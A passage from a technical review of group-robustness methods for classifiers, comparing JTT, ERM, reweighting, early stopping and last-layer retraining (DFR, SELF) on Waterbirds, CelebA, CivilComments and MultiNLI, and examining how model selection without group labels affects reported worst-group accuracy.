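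These numbers call for caution for two reasons. First, Idrissi and colleagues give the drops only as averages over four datasets, so a very large drop on one dataset could account for much of the average. Second, giving every method the same number of trials puts methods with more hyperparameters at a disadvantage. On the image datasets, ERM has 105 possible combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size, and 50 draws cover a good part of them. JTT's two extra hyperparameters raise the number to 1,890. The ranges also leave out an upweighting factor of 1, which would turn JTT back into ERM, so the search could not select ordinary training where upweighting did harm. A longer search might therefore have given JTT better results. But a developer who can run only a limited number of trials has the same problem, and it seems right to count the extra searching against the method that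 needs it.

### Why the two papers disagree about ERM

Liu and colleagues also reported an average gain of 16.2 points for JTT over ERM, and their ERM model did have validation labels. Idrissi and colleagues found 0.6. Most of the disagreement is about ERM. Averaged over the four datasets, ERM scores 61.3% in the first paper and 73.5% in the second, while JTT goes from 77.4% to 74.1%. Nearly all of ERM's improvement is on the two image datasets, where the selected settings were quite different:

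| ERM model | Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues | Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues | CelebA, Liu and colleagues | CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Weight decay or ℓ2 penalty | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Batch size | 64 | 4 | 128 | 128 |
| Selected epoch | Any up to 300 | About 257 of 360 | Any up to 50 | About 40 of 60 |
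| Worst-group accuracy | 72.6% | 85.5% | 47.2% | 79.7% |

The search range is the most likely explanation. Liu and colleagues tried three pairs of learning rate and ℓ2 penalty on each image dataset and kept the batch size fixed. They did not try either of the ERM settings that worked best for Idrissi and colleagues. On CelebA, the two selected models have the same learning rate and batch size, but the better one has a thousand times the ℓ2 penalty. Liu and colleagues did try a penalty of 0.1 there, but only with a learning rate ten times lower. They also tried only three settings for ERM on Waterbirds but at least nine for JTT, because they combined the same three pairs with three lengths of training for JTT's first model.

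Early stopping explains less than one might expect, because both papers select the epoch in the same way and the second paper's best ERM checkpoints come at late epochs that the first paper's limits would have allowed. The number of updates may matter more than the number of epochs. On Waterbirds, 257 epochs with batches of four images take about 308,000 updates, while 300 epochs with batches of 64 take at most 22,500.

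ERM does need some form of regularization, however. Idrissi and colleagues repeated the selection with validation labels but allowed only models with a weight decay of 0.0001 and no early stopping. ERM fell 9.4 points to 64.1%, close to Liu and colleagues' 61.3%. The two papers probably also differ in other training details, so this does not prove that regularization caused the gap.

*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) also supports the stronger ERM figures. It lists an ERM model selected with validation labels at 86.7% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA, results it credits to Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang. Liu and colleagues' JTT scores 86.7% and 81.1%. Against a well-tuned ERM model, JTT's 14-point advantage on Waterbirds disappears and its 34-point advantage on CelebA shrinks to about three points.

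### Copied baselines and the MaskTune comparison

Many later papers repeat these results without rerunning the experiment. An influential example is a table in *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) that lists methods on CelebA with and without validation labels. JTT falls from 81.1% to 40.6%, LfF from 77.2% to 24.4% and CVaR DRO from 64.4% to 36.1%, exactly the numbers Liu and colleagues reported. Tsirigotis and colleagues then cite the MaskTune table to show that robust methods degrade without labels, so the drop in all three papers comes from a single experiment.

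The copying also introduced errors. The table gives each of the three methods the same average accuracy under both selection rules, for example 88.0% for both JTT models. Two models whose worst-group accuracies differ by 40 points are unlikely to have identical averages, and Liu and colleagues report 88.0% for the model tuned for worst-group accuracy. The table also lists ERM's 47.2% as a result without validation labels, although that model used them. This makes JTT without labels appear worse than ERM without labels. Tsirigotis and colleagues make the same mistake with ERM's 72.6% and 47.2%.

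MaskTune first trains an ERM model fully, then computes a heat map for each training image showing which pixels contributed most to the prediction. It covers those pixels and trains the model for one more epoch on the masked images, so that the model has to use other evidence for the class. If the first model relied on the background, the mask should hide much of it.

On CelebA, MaskTune reached 78.0%, about the same as ERM selected with group labels. It used no group labels in training or, according to Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, in model selection. The main uncertainty is how they chose the masking threshold. They tried several and settled on two standard deviations above the mean of the heat map because it "works better in general". They explain that lower thresholds remove too much of the image and higher ones too little, but they do not say what score they used to compare them.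 If it was worst-group accuracy, the method is not fully label-free.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues got their Waterbirds result, 86.4%, on a corrected version of the dataset. They removed images that contained a second bird and fixed some wrong species labels. Their own ERM model scored 80.8% on this version, so the improvement is 5.6 points. They attribute ERM's rise from the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues reported to the corrections, but tuning may explain much of it, since Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% with ERM on the original images.

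Ye and colleagues make the opposite kind of error in their comparison of methods that use no group labels. They list LfF at 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA, which are its results with validation labels. Without them, LfF scores 44.1% and 24.4%. The error overstates the performance of a competing method, so it does not favour their own (92.2% and 84.4%), but it would mislead anyone choosing between the older methods.

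### Repetitions from 2025 and 2026

Results from 2021 are weak evidence about current methods unless someone repeats them, and the recent repetitions are narrow. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* presents POTER, a method that gives more weight to training images that resemble a reference set. For Waterbirds, the reference set is normally the 599 validation images from the two minority groups. A variant without group labels uses all 1,199 validation images as the reference set and selects the model by average validation accuracy. Its worst-group accuracy is only slightly lower, at 89.3% compared with 90.9% for the standard version.

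This result is better than any in the 2021 experiments, but the paper notes that the fairly balanced Waterbirds validation set probably helped. Here, that set provides the reference images and is used to select the model. Without validation labels, GERNE lost almost nothing on Waterbirds but 12.1 points on CelebA, so a CelebA result for POTER would be much more informative. The paper's main comparison also uses weak ERM baselines of 62.6% and 47.7%.

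Other recent work uses a single selection rule for every method, so it cannot show how much each method depends on the group labels. Park and colleagues always select by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels. *Rank2Replace* (2026) selects by the sum of balanced accuracy and macro F1 on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other datasets. Both metrics average over classes and need no group labels.

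*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) runs the same seven methods as Idrissi and colleagues on new image datasets. It compares selecting models by accuracy on the worst group with selecting them by average accuracy on the three worst groups. Both scores require group labels. With four groups, the choice made no significant difference. With many groups, using the three-group average usually led to better models, probably because it is less noisy than the accuracy of a single small group.

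*Contextures* (2025) calls worst-group selection an "oracle" strategy because developers may not know the groups in practice. It reports trying three selection rules without group labels, including average accuracy, for CVaR-type methods, and leaves model selection in this setting as an open problem. Idrissi and colleagues reached the same view in 2021. Some evidence is more encouraging, though. In a 2023 benchmark, Yang and colleagues found a smaller drop when they selected models using scores based on class labels.

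### A test with four numbers

A developer can measure a method's reliance on validation labels by running it and ERM under both selection rules. Let $E_0$ and $M_0$ be the worst-group test accuracies of ERM and the method when selection uses no group labels, and $E_1$ and $M_1$ the accuracies when it does. The comparison that flatters a method most is $M_1 - E_0$, which has two parts:

$$M_1 - E_0 = (E_1 - E_0) + (M_1 - E_1).$$

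The first part is what the labels do for ordinary training, and the second is what the method adds to it. For someone who has no group labels, the relevant gain is $M_0 - E_0$. The test has five steps:

1. Give ERM and the method the same network, data augmentation, search ranges and number of trials. The method's extra hyperparameters have to fit within that number, and their ranges should include any value that turns the method into ERM.
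2. Save a checkpoint and the validation predictions after every epoch. Both rules can then choose from the same training runs, so the second rule costs almost nothing.
3. Decide on the label-free score before looking at any group results, and state the composition of the validation set. If the set is balanced by group, as in Waterbirds, reweight or resample it to the training proportions for this score, even though doing so takes group labels.
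4. Train the selected settings again with new random seeds. *GRIT* (2025), a study of robust training from paired examples, has a good model for this. It tries each setting with three seeds, gives the best three settings two more, and then trains the winner with ten new seeds that all methods share.
5. Report all four numbers with their spread, and the number of validation examples in the smallest group. Delzer and Bender found that even selection by group accuracy became unreliable when the validation set had very few minority examples.

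Methods given the same number of trials can use different amounts of computing time. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, an epoch took about 74 minutes with JTT and 39 with ERM, so a budget measured in hours would allow nearly twice as many trials for ERM.

The table lists published results for the test. A dash means the paper reports no ERM result with a stated selection rule of that kind.

| Method and data | $E_0$ | $E_1$ | $M_0$ | $M_1$ |
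|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, average of four datasets (Idrissi and colleagues) | 57.9% | 73.5% | 54.4% | 74.1% |
| Class reweighting, average of four datasets (Idrissi and colleagues) | 57.9% | 73.5% | 63.1% | 76.2% |
| JTT, Waterbirds (Liu and colleagues) | – | 72.6% | 62.5% | 86.7% |
| JTT, CelebA (Liu and colleagues) | – | 47.2% | 40.6% | 81.1% |
| POTER, Waterbirds | – | – | 89.3% | 90.9% |

In the first row, JTT adds 0.6 points when a developer has validation labels and subtracts 3.5 when they have none. Class reweighting is simpler and does better in both situations, adding 2.7 points with labels and 5.2 without. It still scores 13.1 points lower without the labels, so a method can be useful without group labels and still depend heavily on them.

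The test can also be applied to papers that report fewer numbers. Kumar finds minority examples by slightly altering the inputs to a fully trained model and checking which predictions change, so there is no need to choose an early epoch for the first model. If the Waterbirds figures of 57.3% for ERM and 80.8% for this method both come from label-free selection, they are $E_0$ and $M_0$, and the gain of 23.5 points is impressive. But Idrissi and colleagues report an $E_1$ of 85.5% on the same dataset. The comparison is rough because the training set-ups differ, but a developer who can label the validation images might do better with well-tuned ERM.

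## Why average validation accuracy selects the wrong model

Selecting by average accuracy goes wrong for two reasons. When the validation set resembles the training data, the minority groups have so few images that even a large improvement on them barely changes the average. Also, methods that give extra weight to minority examples usually need early stopping or strong regularization, and these settings tend to lower average accuracy.

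### The arithmetic on CelebA

CelebA's validation set is about as imbalanced as its training set. The image counts below come from LaBonte and colleagues, and the test accuracies are for the ERM model in Liu and colleagues' comparison. The last column is an estimate that combines the two.

| Group | Validation images | Share | ERM accuracy | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 8,535 | 43.0% | 95.1% | 418 |
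| Non-blond men | 8,276 | 41.7% | 99.3% | 58 |
| Blond women | 2,874 | 14.5% | 89.1% | 313 |
| Blond men | 182 | 0.9% | 47.2% | 96 |

JTT raises worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 81.1%. If blond men are still its worst group, this adds

$$\frac{182}{19{,}867} \times (81.1 - 47.2) \approx 0.31$$

points to the average, or about 62 images. A one-point fall in accuracy on non-blond women costs 85 images, which more than cancels the gain. Even a model that got every blond man right would add only half a point.

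JTT's average accuracy is 88.0%, 7.6 points below ERM's 95.6%. That is about 1,500 extra errors on this validation set, so a developer who selects by average accuracy will choose ERM. A larger validation set would not help, because blond men would still make up 0.9% of it.

The extra errors probably come from JTT's treatment of the two classes. By Liu and colleagues' figures, about three quarters of the examples in its error set on CelebA are blond women. JTT repeats that set 50 times, which raises blond people's share of the terms in the loss from 15% to roughly 70%. The second model is therefore likely to label too many people blond, and 85% of the validation portraits show people who aren't. This is an inference, because Liu and colleagues don't report JTT's accuracy for each group.

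Group DRO loses less average accuracy, with an average of 92.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 88.9%, but selection by average accuracy would still favour ERM. Some loss is hard to avoid when the spurious attribute carries real information. In the training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. Suppose the hair in a photograph has an appearance that is ten times as likely for a blond person as for a non-blond one. By Bayes' rule, the person is blond with a probability of 76% if she is a woman and 17% if he is a man. The most accurate rule on average would therefore label the woman blond and the man non-blond, even though their hair looks the same. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off, in which relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on data like the training data.

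Average accuracy still carries some information about robustness. In Liu and colleagues' CelebA comparison, the four robust methods rank in the same order by average accuracy as by worst-group accuracy (Group DRO, JTT, LfF, CVaR DRO). ERM is the exception, with the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy. But Liu and colleagues had already selected all these models by worst-group accuracy, so the agreement may not hold among untuned candidates.

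### Why upweighting wears off

The effect of example weights is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which predicts one of two classes, $y = \pm 1$, from the sign of $w^\top x$. Suppose the data are *linearly separable*, meaning that some $w$ classifies every training example correctly. Training with a positive weight $a_n$ on each example minimizes

$$\sum_n a_n\, e^{-y_n w^\top x_n}.$$

For examples that the classifier gets confidently right, this exponential loss is close to ordinary cross-entropy. Now write $w = s\,u$, where $s$ is the length of $w$ and $u$ its direction. Only the direction affects the predicted class. The *margin* $m_n = y_n u^\top x_n$ measures how far an example lies on the correct side of the boundary. Once all margins are positive, a larger $s$ reduces every term, so $w$ keeps growing as training continues. The ratio between the terms of two examples $i$ and $j$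 is

$$\frac{a_i}{a_j}\, e^{-s(m_i - m_j)}.$$

For example, suppose a waterbird on land has a weight of 100 and a margin of 2, and a landbird has a weight of 1 and a margin of 1. At $s = 1$, the waterbird contributes 37 times as much to the loss as the landbird. Their contributions are equal at $s = 4.6$, and at $s = 10$ the landbird contributes 220 times as much as the waterbird. The balance reverses because the weight is a fixed factor, while the effect of the margin grows exponentially with $s$.

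Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where this process ends. The direction of $w$ converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, the solution of

$$\min_w \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_n w^\top x_n \ge 1 \;\text{ for every } n.$$

The weights $a_n$ do not appear in this problem. Repeating an example 100 times only repeats its constraint, but deleting it removes the constraint and can change the solution. Idrissi and colleagues point out that this is why subsampling can have a lasting effect where reweighting does not.

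Early stopping ends training while $s$ is still small. An ℓ2 penalty grows with $s$, so $s$ settles at a finite value and the weights keep some influence. If the penalty held $s$ at 2 in the example, the waterbird would still contribute about 13 times as much as the landbird.

The theorem covers linear models, but Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found similar behaviour in neural networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs there was no clear relation between the weights and that number. An ℓ2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Removing images from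 one class had a lasting effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained these findings formally.

However, Byrd and Lipton's residual networks kept some of the weighting effect after 1,000 epochs if they used batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. The networks that Liu and colleagues trained on Waterbirds and CelebA use it too, so the weights may not wear off completely there. Convergence is also very slow. In Soudry and colleagues' result, the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, found that convergence was too slow to explain the results of retraining a last layer. Real training runs therefore stop before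 convergence, and the remaining influence of the weights depends on when training stops and on the penalty.

Byrd and Lipton ended by asking whether there is a principled way to choose these two settings. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose them by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data.

### What the network learns once the weights stop mattering

Fading weights would do little harm if the network had already learned to recognize the birds. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, explain why a large network may not have. A network that can fit every training example can do so by using the shortcut and memorizing the exceptions, or by using the real feature and memorizing the examples where that feature is unclear. They argue that training favours whichever option requires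 less memorization. In Waterbirds, 240 of the 4,795 images are exceptions to the background shortcut. By this argument, a network that would misclassify more than about 5% of the images using the birds themselves has less to memorize if it uses the background.

One experiment varied model size while giving every group equal total weight in the loss. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified some training images but had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. Networks large enough to fit every training image had worst-group accuracy below 40%, even though their average accuracy was higher. A developer who chose network size by average accuracy would therefore pick a model with poor worst-group accuracy.

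In simulations, larger models did worse on the worst group only when the majority groups were large enough and the spurious feature was informative enough compared with the real feature. With equal numbers of majority and minority examples, larger models did better.

### Evidence from early stopping and regularization

Sagawa and colleagues' first Group DRO experiments, from 2019, show both problems at once. These are test accuracies:

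| Group DRO setting | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, default | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong ℓ2 penalty | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, default | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 81.4% | 77.7% |

On both datasets, average accuracy is higher with the default setting. On CelebA, the default scores 2.9 points higher than early stopping on average but 47.2 points lower on the worst group. Training accuracy would not have revealed the problem either, because the default model classified every CelebA training image correctly, including those of blond men.

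When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT, LfF and CVaR DRO by average accuracy, the selected models also typically had weaker ℓ2 penalties and had trained for more epochs. This fits the large drops in worst-group accuracy they measured when tuning without validation group labels.

JTT also requires choosing $T$, the number of epochs to train its first model. On Waterbirds, only values between about 40 and 60 work well. If training stops too soon, the first model has not yet learned the majority groups well, and many ordinary images end up in the error set. If it continues too long, the minority images drop out of the set. The first model's average accuracy doesn't help to find the right range, because it can keep rising while the error set becomes less useful.

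When Idrissi and colleagues restricted training to weak weight decay and no early stopping, their ERM result came close to Liu and colleagues'. The restriction also shows how much each of the other methods depends on regularization. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets. The middle column is calculated from the drops Idrissi and colleagues report, and the last two columns compare each method with ERM under the same restriction.

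| Method | All settings | Weak regularization only | Lead over ERM, all settings | Lead over ERM, weak regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 64.1% | – | – |
| JTT | 74.1% | 64.2% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Class reweighting | 76.2% | 69.7% | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6% | 61.1% | −3.9 | −3.0 |
| Group reweighting | 78.4% | 66.4% | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 77.3% | 5.3 | 13.2 |
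| Group DRO | 80.5% | 70.2% | 7.0 | 6.1 |

Group reweighting loses 12 points and group subsampling only 1.5, although both give every group equal influence. ERM has no weights whose effect could fade, yet it loses 9.4 points, so fading cannot explain the whole loss. Each method's lead over ERM is the better measure. This lead halves for group reweighting and more than doubles for group subsampling, as the linear theory would suggest.

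Class reweighting does not fit this pattern, because its lead grows without early stopping. The short training runs on text may be part of the reason. Idrissi and colleagues trained on MultiNLI and CivilComments for only seven epochs, while Byrd and Lipton needed more than 100 before the effect of extreme weights stabilised in BERT, the same kind of language model. Even without early stopping, training on these two datasets may therefore have ended while class weights still mattered.

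The settings that worked best also follow the theory. On Waterbirds, the best group-reweighting model came from epoch 3 of 360 and had a weight decay of 1. The best group-subsampling model came from about epoch 175 and had a weight decay of 0.01. But subsampled epochs are much shorter, so this model had processed less than three times as many images as the reweighted one.

Idrissi and colleagues also suggest that reweighting with early stopping resembles subsampling, because the network sees every minority image but only some of the majority images. They estimate that it sees 44% of the majority images in three epochs on CelebA. If an epoch draws as many images as the training set contains, however, their formula gives 44% after one epoch and more than 80% after three, so the resemblance is weaker than they suggest.

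### Collapse during longer training

Class balancing can also fail with newer networks. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of balancing classes, training until the loss was close to zero. Upsampling, their name for class reweighting, draws rare-class examples more often, while upweighting multiplies the loss on those examples instead. Subsetting is their name for class subsampling. With upsampling and upweighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during training and ended no better than without balancing.

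They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the minority group within the rare class. On CelebA, class balancing shows the network each blond man almost six times as often as each non-blond person, and there are only 1,387 blond men to memorize. Well-tuned early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse, but a developer without group labels cannot easily tune it well.

Subsetting avoids this repetition but can discard examples from a small group. On Waterbirds, it cuts the landbirds by a factor of 3.31, which leaves about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water and lowers worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, the small group belongs to the rare class, so subsetting keeps all the blond men. A compromise that discards some of the common class and then upsamples the rare class until the two are balanced beat all three methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but it did not beat subsetting on CelebA.

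Balancing by group instead of class does not prevent this collapse. Zhang reports it on CelebA and CivilComments for both group-balanced upsampling and upweighting, and on MultiNLI for upweighting. So even a developer with a group label for every training example still has to decide when to stop training.

### CivilComments and MultiNLI

JTT's first model is supposed to do badly on minority groups early in training and improve later. In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on CivilComments instead fell as ERM training went on. The 2024 paper attributes this fall to the class-balanced upsampling in those runs. If that is correct, CivilComments is another case of collapse, and it does not show that plain ERM gets worse with training.

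The makeup of JTT's error set also supports the suspicion that JTT's advantage on CivilComments comes mostly from class balancing. In Liu and colleagues' breakdown, toxic comments about each of the eight identities are about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data. If the error set were drawn evenly from toxic comments alone, they would be about 8.8 times as common, because 11.3% of all comments are toxic. The error set therefore seems to consist almost entirely of toxic comments, whatever identity they mention. Repeating it six times, as JTT does here, raises the toxic share of the loss terms to a little over 40%, which is close to ordinary class balancing.

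Class balancing also needs careful tuning on this dataset. The five best class-reweighting settings in Idrissi and colleagues' search had worst-group accuracies between 52.6% and 68.3%, compared with 70.2% to 71.8% for group subsampling.

MultiNLI is a more serious exception. Only 7% of its training pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, so a model has to learn something else to classify the other 93%. In Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 experiments, upweighting small groups did not help even with tuned regularization and early stopping. Upweighting gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for Group DRO. A stronger ℓ2 penalty did not help either.

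Idrissi and colleagues suspect that equal group weights are too blunt for such a mild correlation. Entailments with a negation word make up 0.7% of the data, and equal weighting raises their share of the loss to 17% regardless of how well the model classifies them. Group DRO instead adjusts the weights according to the losses. The effect of weights wears off during training, which explains much of what happens on Waterbirds and CelebA, but not why upweighting fails on MultiNLI even with early stopping. Selecting by average accuracy still picks the worse of the two Group DRO models in the table above.

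### What to watch in the training curves

A developer who uses reweighting should first find the epoch at which training accuracy approaches 100%. After that epoch, reducing the error on one example no longer requires increasing it on another, so the weights are likely to matter less and less. If the checkpoint with the best average accuracy comes after that epoch, the developer should compare it with earlier checkpoints and with models trained under a stronger penalty.

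An unweighted ERM run with otherwise identical settings is a useful control. Byrd and Lipton's measure, the share of images that a model assigns to each class, requires no labels. If the shares for the weighted and unweighted models start far apart and then converge, the weights are probably losing their effect. The weights can also lose their effect without this pattern appearing, because a network can change its predictions for a small group without changing the overall shares much.

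Separate training and validation curves for each class can show a collapse in progress, with perfect training accuracy on the rare class while validation accuracy on that class falls. These curves are less useful when the minority group is a small part of its class. On CelebA, for example, accuracy on the blond class can stay steady while accuracy on blond men collapses.

For JTT, the developer should also record the size and class makeup of the error set at each candidate $T$. If the set is nearly empty, JTT has almost nothing to upweight when it trains the second model. If nearly all of the set comes from one class, JTT is mostly rebalancing classes.

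If some validation examples have group labels, each group should have its own curve, because the worst group can change during training. Early checkpoints are especially important because the best reweighted Waterbirds model was at epoch 3, and saving a checkpoint every ten epochs would miss it.

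## Retraining the last layer with fewer group labels

Penalties and stopping points are hard to choose partly because testing each candidate requires training a whole network from scratch. Last-layer retraining avoids most of that search, because refitting one linear layer of a trained ERM network is quick and leaves few settings to choose. The original method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), needs group labels for the refit, but later versions try to do without them.

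### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Train a network by ERM on the training set, without group labels or early stopping.
2. Split the group-labelled validation set in half. From the first half, keep every example of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
3. Run these examples through the frozen network and record their embeddings $\phi(x)$. Fit a new last layer $w$ to them with an ℓ1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes many of them to zero.
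4. Repeat the fit for seven penalty strengths and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the second half.
5. Return to the whole validation set with that penalty $\lambda$, draw ten group-balanced subsets $B_1, \dots, B_{10}$, fit a layer to each, and average the ten layers:

$$\hat w_k = \arg\min_w \sum_{(x,y) \in B_k} \ell(w^\top \phi(x), y) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1, \qquad \hat w = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{k=1}^{10} \hat w_k.$$

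On Waterbirds, each of these subsets has 532 images (133 per group), but the embedding has 2,048 features, so a last layer trained without a regularization penalty can easily fit noise.

DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI, and from 55.6% to 70.1% on the sixteen-group version of CivilComments.

DFR uses group labels both to balance the subsets and to choose the penalty. Balancing matters far more, since DFR still reached 87.7% on Waterbirds and 86.0% on CelebA without a penalty.

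DFR also makes the tuning of the first network less important. With one choice of weight decay, the ERM network scored 24.1% on Waterbirds, and refitting its last layer raised this to 88.0%. The labelled second stage of ProME, the method of Wang and colleagues, similarly reduced the effect of first-stage tuning.

### Why refitting one layer can be enough

DFR is based on the idea that ERM already learns the *core features*, which define the class, such as the shape of the bird, but that the last layer gives too much weight to spurious features. If this is right, a small balanced dataset is enough to correct the last layer's weights.

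Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by showing their Waterbirds networks the same birds on a plain grey background. The network trained at the usual 95% correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network that had seen no minority images in training scored 38.4% and 94.0%. A network trained on grey backgrounds from the start reached 95.5%, so the other two had learned to recognize the birds almost as well as it had.

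A harder test used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a more complex object, which defined the class, in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the class perfectly in training, the networks relied on it completely and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Retraining the last layer still recovered high accuracy when the bottom half showed other digits or clothing, but it did much less well when the bottom half showed cars or trucks. A simple enough shortcut can therefore keep a network from learning a difficult core feature.

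DFR also depends on the network having already learned good features. The Waterbirds networks start from weights trained on ImageNet. Without this pretraining, DFR reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, probably because 4,795 images are too few to learn good features from. On CelebA, which has 162,770 images, it reached 85.0%, also without pretraining.

Refitting also works better on examples the network has not seen. When the balanced subsets came from the training set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments. A network can memorize the minority examples it trains on, so their embeddings differ from those of new examples. A developer who has group labels only for the training set can avoid this by holding the minority groups out of the first stage and using them for the refit. This gave 89.0% on CelebA and 66.5% on CivilComments.

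### Removing the labels in stages

LaBonte and colleagues measured how much of DFR's benefit depends on the group labels. Their version of DFR has a fixed ℓ2 penalty, so it uses group labels only for balancing. They refitted the last layer on half of the validation set with group balancing, with class balancing, and without balancing. The ERM model in the first row was trained on the same data, including that half of the validation set. CivilComments has four groups here.

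| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM, no refit | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Refit without balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Refit balanced by class | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Refit balanced by group (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

The group counts explain most of this pattern. On CelebA, blond men make up 0.9% of the held-out portraits. Class balancing raises their share to about 3%, and group balancing raises it to 25%. On CivilComments, class balancing alone brings all four groups to between 19% and 31%, so group labels can improve little further. The three MultiNLI classes are already equal in size, so class balancing changes nothing.

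The Waterbirds column overstates how well the versions without group labels perform, because balancing the classes in the Waterbirds validation set also balances its groups.

Another experiment by LaBonte and colleagues suggests what would happen otherwise. They kept the classes balanced and the total size constant but replaced minority images with majority images of the same class. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.4% with full group balance to 63.1% when minority birds made up about 6% of each class, close to the 5% in the training data. The ERM network had reached 72.4% before the refit. The 63.1% figure is very noisy because so few minority images remained, but accuracy clearly fell.

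The same experiment on CelebA separates the effect of class balance from that of group balance. The ERM network scored 44.1% before refitting. A class-balanced refit reached 61.1% with two or three blond men in the set, 78.2% with 23, and 88.7% with 92, a quarter of the set. Class balance therefore accounts for a little over a third of the improvement, and adding more blond men accounts for the rest.

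### Holding out 5% of the training data

Developers often have no separate held-out set to spare. LaBonte and colleagues therefore trained a class-balanced ERM network on 95% of the training data and refitted its last layer, again with class balancing, on the other 5%. They tuned nothing and used no group labels, even for model selection. However, they took their fixed settings from earlier papers, which may have used group labels to tune them.

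| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM on all training data | 72.6% | 66.3% | 60.2% | 67.4% |
| ERM on 95%, refit on 5% | 72.4% | 74.1% | 80.7% | 64.4% |

The paper reports an improvement of up to 17 points, but these figures show gains of 20.5 points on CivilComments, 7.8 on CelebA and none on Waterbirds. Another of its tables, which reports the best of four splits, shows gains of 17.7 points on CivilComments and 4.8 on Waterbirds. Choosing the best split by worst-group accuracy would require group labels, so the results from the fixed 5% split are the safer guide. The lack of improvement on Waterbirds is unsurprising because 5% of its training set is about 240 images, and only about three of those show waterbirds on land.

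LaBonte and colleagues suggest that results on MultiNLI get worse because the ERM network needs as much data as possible. This can't be the whole explanation, because the result was still only 64.7% in the staged experiment, where the first network was trained on the full training set and the refit used validation data.

They called the method a "free lunch" but did not explain why it works even though both parts of the data are equally imbalanced. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) revisited this question in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Their measurements did not support their first hypothesis, that ERM clusters each class's embeddings tightly on the training data but not on held-out data, so that refitting the last layer on held-out data finds a better boundary.

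They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in both stages from 0.05 to 1, keeping the amount of data constant. Refitting gave significant gains over ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. It did not improve results on any of the four ordinary benchmarks when both stages were equally imbalanced and neither used class balancing. Results on the two image datasets were similar with a Swin Transformer, a newer type of image network.

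Hill and colleagues attribute the 20 points on CivilComments largely to a weak baseline. The 2023 paper trained its ERM networks with class-balanced upsampling, which makes worst-group accuracy collapse on CelebA and CivilComments. Refitting a linear layer on fixed features does not cause the same collapse. It brought these networks back to about the level of the best class-balanced ERM, and exceeded that level by at least one standard deviation in three combinations of balancing methods.

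This partly explains the result, which is still useful to someone without group labels. LaBonte and colleagues report 76.8% on CelebA and 78.9% on CivilComments for class-balanced ERM when group labels guide early stopping. The 5% refit gets 74.1% and 80.7% without group labels. In effect, it replaces a stopping decision that would otherwise need them.

### SELF

Class balancing does not find the blond men among the blond people. *Selective last-layer finetuning* (SELF), also by LaBonte and colleagues, tries to pick out such examples by comparing two copies of the network, the final model $f$ and an early-stopped checkpoint $g$. From a held-out set $X$, it takes the $n$ examples on which their predictions differ most:

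$$D = \arg\max_{S \subseteq X,\; |S| = n} \; \sum_{x \in S} c(f(x), g(x)).$$

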